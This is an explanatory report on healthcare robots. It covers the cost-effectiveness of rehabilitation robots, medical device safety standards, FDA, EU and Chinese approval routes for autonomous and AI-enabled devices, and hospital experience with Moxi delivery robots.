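A health service that pays for rehabilitation can ask how much health it gets for its money. British economists usually measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poorer health as less. The usual spending limit is £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained.

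In RATULS, six months of care cost an average of £5,387 per patient with the robot, £4,451 with enhanced therapy and £3,785 with usual care. The robot and usual-care groups both had 0.212 quality-adjusted life years, so the extra £1,602 for the robot produced no measurable health gain. Enhanced therapy produced slightly more quality-adjusted life years, but each extra one cost £74,100, which was also too expensive for a payer to fund.

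US Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people and some younger disabled people, took a different approach to personal exoskeletons, which people with spinal cord injuries wear to walk at home. Medicare can pay only for items in categories that the law allows, according to CMS (2026), the agency that runs the programme. MassDevice reports that Medicare has classified exoskeletons as braces since January 2024. This made payment possible, but each claim must still meet the other legal criteria, including that the device is reasonable and necessary for that patient.

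CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment (DME) Center* gives the purchase fee as about $91,032 from April 2024. Medicare normally adjusts such fees every year, so the 2026 amount may differ. CMS based the fee on the average price other payers paid, not on an estimate of how much the device improves people's lives. The price a few insurers agree to can therefore become the benchmark for a much larger insurer.

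The ReWalk, one of the exoskeletons that Medicare's fee covers, is cleared for people with injuries between the middle and lower back, according to Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas' *Powered Exoskeleton for Ambulation in Patients With Lower-Limb Disabilities* (2025). The clearance also requires assessment and training for the user, and supervision by a specially trained companion. Someone who lives alone might therefore qualify medically but be unable to use it.

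The stroke trials don't show whether the exoskeleton is worth $91,000, because they tested training sessions in clinics. *Can robot-assisted gait training improve walking and activity abilities* found eight randomised trials in people with spinal cord injuries, but these also compared robot training with conventional rehabilitation. A person who wears an exoskeleton at home wants to walk while wearing it, and may not expect to walk better after taking it off. The most useful evidence for a payer would be how many hours a week people still use the exoskeleton after a year, what they do with it that they couldn't do from a wheelchair, and how often it injures them.

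### Where therapists are scarce

Supporters of rehabilitation robots can reply that many of these comparisons are unfair. In the Korean and Austrian trials, the alternative to the robot was equal time with a trained therapist, which many patients can't get. A robot that works about as well as a therapist could help a great deal where patients would otherwise get very little therapy or none.

This is a good objection to the trials that matched therapy time, but a weaker one to RATULS, which also included a usual-care group. Adding robot training to usual care restored arm function no better than usual care alone. Usual care in Britain includes some therapy, so the robot might still have helped people who would otherwise have had none.

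The reply also depends on the robot saving staff time. RATULS had one therapist for each patient in the robot sessions, so it saved none. An earlier American trial of the MIT-Manus, the VA Robotics Trial, is more encouraging. Rodgers and colleagues report that robot training and equally intensive human therapy produced results that did not differ significantly, and that the robot training cost $5,152 per patient, compared with $7,382 for the human therapy. But the main cost calculation assumed that two patients used the robotic equipment at once, so a clinic that can't supervise two at a time may not save anything. Total health-care costs after 36 weeks were also similar in all the groups.

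Where therapists are scarce, the fairest comparison may be with exercises that patients do by themselves. The REM-AVC trial, which Rodgers and colleagues also describe, compared an arm-training device with the same amount of self-rehabilitation and found no difference in impairment. Arm robots cost $9,000 to $100,000, according to Liu and colleagues, and a sheet of exercises costs almost nothing. The case for a robot is stronger for people with severe weakness, who may be unable to do those exercises without help.

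To test the argument properly, a trial would have one therapist supervise several robots, or supervise patients remotely, and compare the results with those of whatever care the patients would otherwise receive. *Telerehabilitation robotics for upper limb rehabilitation after stroke (TRUST)* (Shankar, Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a trial of arm robots in remote rehabilitation at several sites in Singapore.

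## Meeting safety standards and getting regulatory approval

A robot that helps patients in trials must still meet the safety rules of each country where its maker wants to sell it. Medical devices usually need an outside check or a regulator's permission before the first sale, while most other robots face fewer checks, so the maker needs to know early which rules apply.

### Which robots count as medical devices

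Under US law, a machine is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. EU law applies a similar test. A surgical robot qualifies, as does an exoskeleton that retrains walking after a stroke. A delivery robot usually doesn't, even if it carries medicines, because it doesn't treat patients, so it only has to meet general rules on product and workplace safety.

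A companion robot that chats and plays music isn't usually a medical device, but its maker's claims can make it one. PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, is a medical device in the United States because its maker sells it there as a therapy. A robot can also be a medical device without touching a patient. In 2023 the FDA authorised Xenex's ultraviolet robot, which works in empty rooms, to reduce microbes on the surfaces of medical equipment.

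These definitions give makers a reason to avoid medical claims. A humanoid robot may not need FDA authorisation to tidy an operating room between patients, but it would need authorisation to hold back tissue during surgery. Years of safe tidying would be weak evidence that the robot could hold back tissue safely.

### What the technical standards test

A technical standard sets out requirements that a laboratory or auditor can check. Most standards are voluntary, but regulators accept compliance as evidence of safety, so makers rarely ignore them.

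| Standard and edition | Robots it applies to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, 2019 | All medical devices | How the maker finds, estimates and reduces risks |
| IEC 60601-1, 2005, amended 2012 and 2020 | All electrical medical equipment | Electric shock, heat, moving parts and faults |
| IEC 80601-2-77, 2019, amended 2023 | Surgical robots | Extra requirements for robot arms and their instruments |
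| IEC 80601-2-78, 2019, amended 2024 | Rehabilitation robots | Extra requirements for machines that move or support an impaired body |
| ISO 13482, 2014 | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Collisions, falls, loss of balance and similar hazards |
| ISO/TS 15066, 2016 | Industrial robots that work beside people | Limits on force and pressure when a robot touches someone |
| IEC 63310, 2025 | Care robots in connected homes | How well the robot performs its functions |

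ISO has been preparing a replacement for ISO 13482 that covers service robots more broadly, so a buyer should check which edition a robot's certificate refers to. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the industrial robot standard, now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066.

ISO 14971 describes a procedure, not a laboratory test. The maker lists everything about the device that could hurt someone, estimates each risk, reduces it and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, which makers often split in two:

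P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then hurts someone. Suppose a lifting robot loses its grip in one transfer out of 1,000 (P₁), and one slip in five injures the patient (P₂). The chance of injury is then 1 in 5,000 per transfer, or about one injury every 500 days on a ward with ten transfers a day. ISO 14971 doesn't set a limit on this chance, so the maker has to set one and justify it. The maker must also try to remove the hazard by design before adding guards or alarms, and may rely on warnings only as a last resort.

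The IEC 60601 family of standards sets concrete tests. A laboratory measures, for example, how much current leaks from the equipment into the patient. For a part that may touch the heart, the limit is 10 microamperes in normal use and 50 after a single fault, such as a broken earth wire. The principle is that no single fault may make the equipment dangerous. The standards for surgical and rehabilitation robots apply this principle to movement, since an arm that drifts during a power cut could tear tissue, and a motor that pushes a stiff knee too far could injure it.

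ISO 13482 covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them, but it excludes medical devices. Which standard applies therefore depends partly on what the maker claims the robot is for. A walking aid for healthy older people may fall under ISO 13482, while a nearly identical machine sold for rehabilitation after a stroke falls under IEC 80601-2-78.

ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press steadily on a person's abdomen with up to 110 newtons and on the face with up to 65. A brief impact may reach twice the steady limit on most of the body, but not on the face. These limits suit factory workers because they rest partly on pain tests with healthy adults. A frail person with thin skin could bruise at much lower forces, and the robot bathing benchmark allows only 21 newtons on the abdomen.

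IEC 63310 covers whether a care robot works well enough to be useful to an older person at home. It complements the safety standards but can't replace them.

### What the standards leave open

Most of these tests depend on engineers being able to describe in advance what the machine should do, such as stop its arm within a set distance or sound an alarm when a sensor fails. A learned policy turns camera images into movements, and nobody can list all the images it might receive. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image in which each pixel is black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

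P₁ is usually estimated by testing a sample, but this leaves it very uncertain. For example, SRT-H's eight successful pig gallbladder operations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. A maker could follow every step of ISO 14971 and still have to guess P₁, the most important number in the calculation, and the guess would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

One practical solution is to put the learned software inside a conventional program that engineers can test thoroughly. The live-rabbit experiment had such a program, which stopped the arm near the limits of its joints. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in UpDoc, software that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the user, but a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions.

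Safety standards work best for hazards that engineers can measure. A conventional program can limit a surgical robot's force, speed and working area, but it can't easily check that the robot is about to cut the right tube. The IEC's guidance on autonomy, IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017), helps manufacturers describe which parts of a task the machine monitors, plans, chooses and carries out, but it doesn't specify how many trials a control policy has to pass.

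### The US approval routes

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices can go on sale without a review. Other devices generally take one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Target for FDA's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 90 days |
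| De Novo | No comparable device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Specific safeguards can control the risks, and the benefits outweigh them | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | The device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel |

The targets leave out the time that makers spend answering the FDA's questions.

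A De Novo decision creates a new category that later products can use. The ReWalk exoskeleton received one in 2014, and the FDA attached conditions such as clinical testing and a training programme for users. Makers of later exoskeletons could apply for 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with an existing one, if they met the same conditions.

The FDA has cleared most surgical robots through its 510(k) route. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986*, a copy of an FDA record, shows how quick this can be. Intuitive applied on 12 December 2025 to sell new force-sensing instruments for the da Vinci, and the FDA found them substantially equivalent 89 days later. The instruments are Class II devices under a regulation originally written for endoscopes.

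### Why equivalence to a surgeon's robot is a poor test

A 510(k) review compares the new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. Suppose a maker wants to sell a robot that clips and cuts the bile duct by itself, and chooses the da Vinci as the predicate. The review would go roughly as follows:

1. The predicate has to be legally on sale, which the da Vinci is.
2. The two devices must have the same intended use. The maker could argue that both help to remove gallbladders.
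3. The reviewers compare the technology. It differs, because a learned policy chooses the movements.
4. The reviewers decide whether that difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. If it does, the robot is not substantially equivalent.
5. If it doesn't, test data must show that the new robot is as safe and effective as the old one.

The comparison fails at the fourth step. The FDA's record of a recent da Vinci model, reproduced in Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098); da Vinci E-200 Generator*, describes a surgeon at a console who moves the instruments with hand controls and foot pedals. Reviewers of that machine need to know whether the instruments follow the surgeon's hands accurately, but not whether the robot can tell the duct from the artery, because the surgeon does that. An autonomous robot would take over the surgeon's judgement, which was not part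 of the predicate device, so its maker would probably need a De Novo decision or premarket approval.

SAGES (2025), a society of surgeons, makes the related criticism that current device classes suit products with fixed functions, not machines that combine hardware with AI.

Autonomy doesn't always rule out the 510(k) route. The FDA has cleared robots that mill bone by themselves, but those robots follow a fixed plan that reviewers can inspect before the operation. A maker could also move towards autonomy gradually, with software that first steers the camera, then holds tissue and finally stitches. If each version served as the predicate for the next, every comparison might look reasonable even though the last robot had little in common with the first. Reviewers can prevent this only if they also consider how much the product has changed since the first version.

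### Agreeing software changes in advance

A maker may want to retrain a policy after the robot goes on sale, for example to handle a new instrument. A significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree certain changes with the FDA in the original application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

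The plan has to describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If an update meets the agreed criteria, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, or goes beyond the plan, the normal rules apply. Competitors who use the device as a predicate have to compare their own devices with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan.

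For the retractor robot, a plan might allow training on new retractors as long as the robot still met agreed success rates for grasping the instrument and holding the tissue. Removing that robot's instrument mask hurt performance only slightly in simulation but severely on the real robot, so testing updates only in simulation could miss a serious drop in performance.

These plans suit improvements to an existing function better than new kinds of autonomy. A maker could reasonably use one to make a robot hold tissue more steadily, but it would be a poor way to let the robot start cutting, because cutting raises risks the original review didn't cover.

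Robot makers also have less control when they build on another company's model. If the supplier of a vision-language-action model changes it, the robot may move differently even though its maker changed nothing. The maker would need either a fixed copy of the model or a contract that guarantees notice of changes.

### The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce new content such as text or images). The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, according to its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA asked the public to answer the paper's 26 questions by 19 October.

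The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm an incorrect output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Lenz compares the two scales to ISO 14971, since less supervision makes harm more likely.

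The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show that software can rank low on one scale and high on the other. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, although the software only gives advice. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Using both scales seems more useful for robots than using the autonomy level alone. A delivery robot that drives itself down a corridor is highly autonomous, but its mistakes will usually do less harm than those of a robot that suggests where a surgeon should cut.

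The FDA is also considering tests modelled on the way doctors qualify. Medical schools examine students' knowledge and skills, then supervise the new doctors' work, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. The agency is considering a similar approach because generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for ordinary testing to be practical, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

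A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside clinical care. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the FDA groups these tests under safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, with further tests for software that carries out several steps by itself. One checks whether the software stops for human approval before an irreversible action, which would be a sensible requirement for a robot about to cut a duct. The FDA would test the finished product, not the underlying model on its own.

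The maker would then confirm the results in clinical or realistic conditions. The paper describes five ways to do this, which Innolitics lists from least to most rigorous. The FDA wrote them mainly for software, so the table suggests what each might involve for a surgical robot.

| Method | Possible version for a surgical robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the policy on recordings of past operations | The policy's movements have no effect |
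| Shadow deployment | Let the policy propose movements during live surgery without carrying them out | The policy's movements still have no effect |
| Standardised patient interactions | Replace the actors used to test chat software with a phantom | A phantom doesn't bleed or breathe |
| Clinician adjudication | Ask independent surgeons to judge the policy's decisions on real cases | Surgeons can't judge forces from video |
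| Prospective study | Let the robot treat patients under supervision | Rare failures need very many patients |

The first two methods could be misleading for robots. Reviewers can judge a chatbot's answer even when it is hidden from the doctor, but a robot's movement changes what the camera shows next, and the policy must then respond to the result. Shadow deployment could catch a policy that picks the wrong duct, but not one that lunges, as the motorised endoscope did under its first strategy.

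Some of the FDA's other questions apply directly to robots. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency asks how to account for differences between synthetic and real data, a problem similar to the sim-to-real gap. It also asks whether to test the human and the AI as a team, and whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, such as delayed specialist care or no treatment. The last comparison could favour a remotely controlled stroke robot in a hospital with no specialist.

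It isn't clear how many robots the paper would cover. A robot built on a large pretrained model might count as generative AI, but a small policy trained by reinforcement learning to steer a guidewire probably wouldn't. The two could pose the same danger to a patient, so it would be odd to test them under different systems.

### More uncertainty before approval

The most disputed idea in the August paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics helps companies get devices approved, so it has a commercial interest in cheaper approval, but its argument about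 changing software is a good one.

Lenz, who advises device makers, doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency's guidance already allows some questions about effectiveness to be answered after approval, but Lenz has found it reluctant to allow this. One speaker at an advisory meeting wanted stricter rules, arguing that some generative AI devices should automatically be in Class III or go through new, more rigorous regulatory routes, according to a summary published by the FDA.

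The case for waiting until after approval to collect some safety evidence is weaker for surgical robots than for most software. A clinician can often ignore a bad software recommendation, but monitoring detects a robot's wrong cut only after it has injured someone. Waiting seems more reasonable for a rehabilitation robot that applies small forces and has a therapist nearby.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how the scales relate to Classes I to III or how much evidence each combination would require. Until it does, a maker can estimate where its robot falls on the scales but not how that will affect its application.

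### The September draft guidance and the December workshop

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary, says it appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after the first robotic operation in the United States. Kelly reports that the 50 pages cover, among other things:

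- stability, delay and control of the instruments' position
- the surgeon's view
- software, wireless connections and cybersecurity
- sterilization
- clinical data, labelling and training

These topics are useful for a robot that a surgeon controls. Delay, for example, can make an instrument overshoot. But the draft covers only systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots, robots controlled from outside the operating room, and some robotic catheters, although the FDA says parts of it may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems.

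A robot that steers a guidewire to a stroke patient's brain by itself could therefore fall outside the draft for more than one reason. Medmarc reports that another US agency, the health research funder ARPA-H, has offered up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous stroke robots and for microrobots. The funded researchers will have to work out with the FDA, case by case, what evidence their robots need.

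RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements in the draft guidance, and answers about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, asked for guidance that is "more risk based and less prescriptive", according to a Targeted News Service headline. Flexible guidance lets makers choose tests that suit their robots, but makes results from different makers harder to compare.

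The FDA discussed the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The announcement, FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited makers, clinicians and patients to discuss their experience of such robots. Medmarc lists terminology, technical questions, benefits, risks and future policy among the topics. The workshop collected views and didn't set any requirements. Although the FDA discussed remote control and autonomy together, they need different evidence, because a remote surgeon still makes the decisions but depends on the network, while an autonomous robot has to make decisions itself but may not need a network.

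According to the announcement, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" under Executive Order 14434. The change may confuse readers of FDA documents, but it doesn't mean that the devices have become more capable.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalizing the surgical robot guidance and its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. None of these guidance titles refers specifically to autonomous robots.

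### Rules in the European Union and China

In the EU, makers of medical robots apply to a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The EU has no single agency that approves devices, as the FDA does in the US. Several laws can apply to the same robot, and some of their compliance dates have changed.

| EU law | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
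| Medical Device Regulation | Surgical, rehabilitation and other medical robots | In force for new devices since May 2021; many devices approved under the older rules have until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Delivery robots and most other non-medical robots | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Among others, AI in medical devices that need a notified body's check | 2 August 2028 for AI in such products, postponed from August 2027 |

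The Medical Device Regulation requires more evidence as risk increases. It puts devices in the highest risk class if they treat patients and have a diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, as automated defibrillators do. This rule might cover an autonomous robot that examines tissue and decides where to cut, but it would not cover one that only follows the surgeon's hand movements.

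The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including control of training data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products. The delay gives makers and standards bodies more time, but it doesn't suspend the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires makers to show that their software is safe.

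The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an outside check when machine-learning software with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping a delivery robot before it hits someone. It isn't obvious whether this covers a policy that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, so a maker should settle the question with a notified body early.

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, also sorts devices into three classes and generally places surgical robots in the highest one. Under its 2022 guidance on AI devices, changes to the algorithm normally require a new review, while retraining on new data requires one only if performance changes significantly. Makers can therefore retrain a device's software without a new review, but they have to show that performance has stayed about the same.

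China's regulator also offers faster review for innovative devices, and in July 2025 it announced measures to support advanced ones, including medical robots and AI. Chinese approval doesn't allow a maker to sell in the United States or the EU, so a maker that wants to sell in all three markets has to plan its tests for three sets of reviewers.

### Whether benchmarks or clinical evidence hold back approval

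Some people blame slow approval on a lack of shared benchmarks, which is plausible because each maker has to design its own test and persuade the regulator to accept it. Innolitics expects that shared tests would give FDA reviewers scores they could compare across applications. The industry's questions about simulations and animal tests also suggest that makers don't know which results the agency will accept.

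But the FDA has authorised dozens of robots without a shared benchmark. Weak clinical evidence doesn't seem to have prevented clearance of surgeon-controlled robots either, since most of those that Lee and colleagues studied had no data from clinical testing. Objections can still come after clearance. In December 2025, the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP for nipple-sparing mastectomy. A petition published by Northeastern University School of Law (2026) calls this use unproven and asks the agency to withdraw the clearance. It also asks the agency to restore warnings about robots in breast cancer surgery that were removed in 2024. A benchmark score would not resolve the petitioners' complaint, which is about evidence from patients.

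Robots that make their own surgical decisions probably can't rely on a surgeon-controlled predicate, so their makers would have to show directly that the robot is safe and effective. The published evidence for learned surgical policies comes mostly from tests on phantoms, removed organs and a few live animals. Benchmarks can't yet make up for this limited evidence, because a higher score may not mean a better result for patients. For example, the robot in the RATULS trial might have done well on a benchmark of arm movement, but it didn't improve patients' ability to use their arms.

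Weak clinical evidence therefore looks like the bigger obstacle for autonomous robots, though the delay it causes is hard to measure. The FDA doesn't normally publish applications that it rejects or that makers withdraw, so outsiders can't count how many failed for lack of evidence or how many makers never applied.

Benchmarks might help more after the first approval. A hospital robot could receive several software updates a year, and no maker can run a new clinical trial for each one. If a trial had shown that one version helped patients, the maker could use a fixed set of tests on real hardware to check whether the next version performed as well. This would work only if the tests covered the abilities that helped patients, and the maker would need the trial first to identify them.

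## Running a robot in a hospital

Once a hospital has bought a robot, staff have to get it through doors, into lifts and to someone who knows what to do with its load. These difficulties are clearest with delivery robots because they cross the whole building. Moxi, a delivery robot made by Diligent Robotics in Texas, is about five feet tall and has wheels, locking drawers and one arm.

The fullest account of an installation comes from a customer, ChristianaCare, whose *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* describes a pilot at a Delaware hospital with more than 1,000 beds. The pilot ran from April 2022 to August 2025, with two robots at first and later three. The robots were Moxis, according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*. ChristianaCare had a $1.5 million grant for the project and good reason to present it well, but its account openly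 describes what went wrong.

### Preparing the building

Before the launch, the robots spent two months on site, mapping the hospital in supervised runs along the corridors. They worked from a stored map of hallways, ward entrances and delivery points. Staff chose a destination from a list of more than 80, but the names on the map often didn't match the ones nurses used, so some deliveries arrived late or went to the wrong place.

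The hospital has nine floors and 43 lift bays, and at first the robots could not use the lifts alone. Staff had to guide them in and out. In April 2024, two years after the launch, engineers connected the robots to the lift control system, but the robots still rode alone only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. A hospital also needs a rule about sharing lifts. At Tacoma General in Washington state, a Moxi followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her in a corner until it reached its own floor, a colleague told Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*

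The Delaware hospital has more than 2,000 doors. Moxi's arm can press the wall plate that opens a door, and the hospital put up codes at automatic doors for the robot to scan. Some doors still closed before the robot was through. Staff walked the whole site to find the worst doors, then changed timers and badge readers. Nobody had fixed these doors before, probably because a door that closes two seconds early hardly bothers a person.

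Technicians also measured the Wi-Fi signal throughout the building, including the basement, where one of the pharmacies is. Diligent says Moxi 2.0, which it began delivering in August 2026, can finish a task without Wi-Fi and needs no changes to the building (The Robot Report, *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0*, 2026). A buyer could test both claims on the hospital's worst corridor before signing a contract.

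Changes to the building don't always help. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes a Danish hospital that used robots to pull heavy carts through its basement. The hospital marked robot lanes on the floor at corridor junctions, but the robots kept leaving them to avoid people, trucks and boxes, and stopped whenever anyone came too close. The markings had led staff to expect predictable movement, so the robots annoyed them more. The hospital had not run a pilot, which might have revealed the problem when it was easier to fix.

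### Connecting the robot to orders and records

ChristianaCare installed 60 tablets that staff could use to call a robot. Most stood at the nurses' station, so a nurse had to leave the patient, walk to the tablet and work through several screens. The tablets did not save repeat requests or show when the robot would arrive.

The hospital then linked the robots to its electronic records. When a clinician ordered certain equipment, such as a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, the system alerted the equipment room and dispatched a robot, often before the nurse opened the patient's chart. The link worked, and the hospital extended it from 40 beds to 120 within three months. But nurses preferred to fetch urgent equipment themselves because they thought the robot was too slow. For 12 beds, the hospital also tried a button that summoned a robot already loaded with supplies. Nurses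 pressed it so rarely that the hospital cut back the service.

The pharmacy was keener and became one of the busiest senders. Moxi's drawers open only with an authorised badge, which helps keep medicines secure. The handover was the weak point because the robot took insulin to a central point near the nurses' station, not to the nurse who needed it. Nurses reported searching for the insulin or phoning the pharmacy.

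Pharmacy jobs also involved long delays. When the hospital removed the pharmacy from the robots' workflow, the share of pickups that took more than 30 minutes fell from 54% to 18%. The average delivery time stayed at about 38 minutes, so the improvement was not visible in the average alone.

### Infection control

A robot that visits many wards can carry microbes between them on its wheels, handles, screen and loads. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020) describes early pilots of Moxi at three Texas hospitals. At two of them, the robot both delivered clean supplies and took away bags of soiled linen. A hospital that allows this has to decide which loads may follow which, who wipes the robot down between loads, and whether it may enter areas where patients are in isolation. The hospital also needs to check that the robot's casing and sensors can withstand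 the disinfectants it uses.

The drop-off point can also affect costs. Moxi's deliveries of clean linen increased spending in one of the Texas pilots and reduced it in another. Unused linen was wasted if it had been left inside a patient's room, presumably because it then had to go back to the laundry. Staff could reuse linen left in a protected place outside the room.

### Training staff and rescuing the robot

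ChristianaCare first planned to train a few wards as "super users". That wasn't enough, because once the pharmacy could send a robot to any ward, every ward had to know how to receive one. Nurses were often unsure who should unload the drawers and didn't always hear the delivery chime, so some items sat in the robot until somebody claimed them. The hospital added live demonstrations and had the robots deliver snacks, which gave staff a harmless way to practise.

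Someone also has to rescue a robot that gets stuck. ChristianaCare paid "clinical robot associates" to do this, often by remote control. It had one associate per robot at launch, then two for three robots, and finally one for all three, working from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. Deliveries with an associate's help were about five minutes faster, and fewer were extremely late. The team also logged each problem's location, the person responsible and a date for the fix, and reviewed the log every week.

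*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), a study of three Danish hospitals, concludes that they need dedicated support staff and a clear division of responsibility for the robots. Without this, looking after the robots will probably fall to whoever is nearest. *Robots in Hospitals May Create More Work for Staff* (Togeby, 2024) reports that some employees in the study had to follow the robots to make sure they finished their tasks, although the hospitals had bought them to save staff from long walks.

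### Figures from the maker and from hospitals

Most of the widely quoted figures about Moxi come from its maker, Diligent Robotics. The Robot Report gives the company's figure for average task time, and Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries* (2025) gives the company's estimate of the staff time saved.

| Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| In use at more than 25 hospitals (hospital systems, in Proof News' version) | Maker |
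| More than 1.3 million tasks, by nearly 100 robots | Maker |
| Average task time of 20 to 26 minutes | Maker |
| 575,000 staff hours saved over a million deliveries | Maker |
| 16,000 staff hours saved over 40,000 deliveries | Children's Hospital Los Angeles, quoted alongside the maker's announcement of Moxi 2.0 |
| Average delivery time of 38 minutes, median 32 | ChristianaCare |

The claims about how much time Moxi saves look too high. The maker's total works out to about 35 minutes saved per delivery, which is longer than the maker says the robot takes to make one. A person who walks at a normal pace and can use any lift should rarely be slower than the robot.

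Early figures from Los Angeles are even harder to explain. The Children's Hospital Association (2023) reports that in two and a half months Moxi made more than 1,400 deliveries, travelled 73 miles and saved 900 staff hours. A person walking at three miles an hour covers 73 miles in about 24 hours. Even if staff would have walked twice as far as the robot, they would have had to spend more than 850 of the 900 hours waiting for lifts, queuing or dealing with interruptions.

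ChristianaCare's robots made 48,600 deliveries and travelled 8,300 miles, or about 275 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in less than four minutes. Some errands were much longer, and a person also has to walk back, but an average saving of half an hour again seems unlikely.

There seems to be no controlled study of whether Moxi saves nurses time. Tietze and McBride worked with the maker, and their evidence is mostly comments from staff. ChristianaCare concedes that it didn't measure how long the tasks took before it had the robots, so it can't show how much time the robots saved. Nurses received many deliveries but requested few, and the main users were the pharmacy, the equipment room and radiology.

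The robots also made fewer deliveries than the hospital had hoped. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’* reported early on that the hospital expected up to 200 deliveries a day and would eventually have five robots. The final total works out to an average of about 39 a day. When the grant ended, the hospital kept two of its three robots, mainly for equipment and pharmacy deliveries.

MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state, had 14 Moxi robots in five hospitals at the peak of its trial, but stopped using them at Good Samaritan in July 2024 and at Tacoma General in August 2025. Nurses at Good Samaritan told Proof News that the robots got lost between floors, and that they didn't trust the robots with blood samples, which can become unusable if they reach the laboratory late. MultiCare's spokesman said staff didn't use the robots enough to justify the cost, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed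 to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Diligent's chief executive replied that these early installations had helped the company improve how its robots use lifts.

These accounts come from nurses who disliked the robot, and some gave them during a dispute over staffing. Other hospitals are happier with it. Children's Hospital Los Angeles has gone from two robots to three and says use is still growing. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi, and five confirmed they still did. The other nine didn't reply, so these responses don't show how many have stopped.

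Serve Robotics, which makes pavement delivery robots, agreed in January 2026 to buy Diligent for $29 million (Wessling, 2026, *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics*). Diligent had raised more than $100 million. The price suggests that the business had disappointed its investors, but a robot can be useful to a hospital even if its maker loses money on it.

### The same robot on different wards

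Staff on different wards of a hospital can react differently to the same robot. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot, which *How do people react to a robot colleague?* identifies as the TUG, a box-shaped robot made by Aethon. One worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying.

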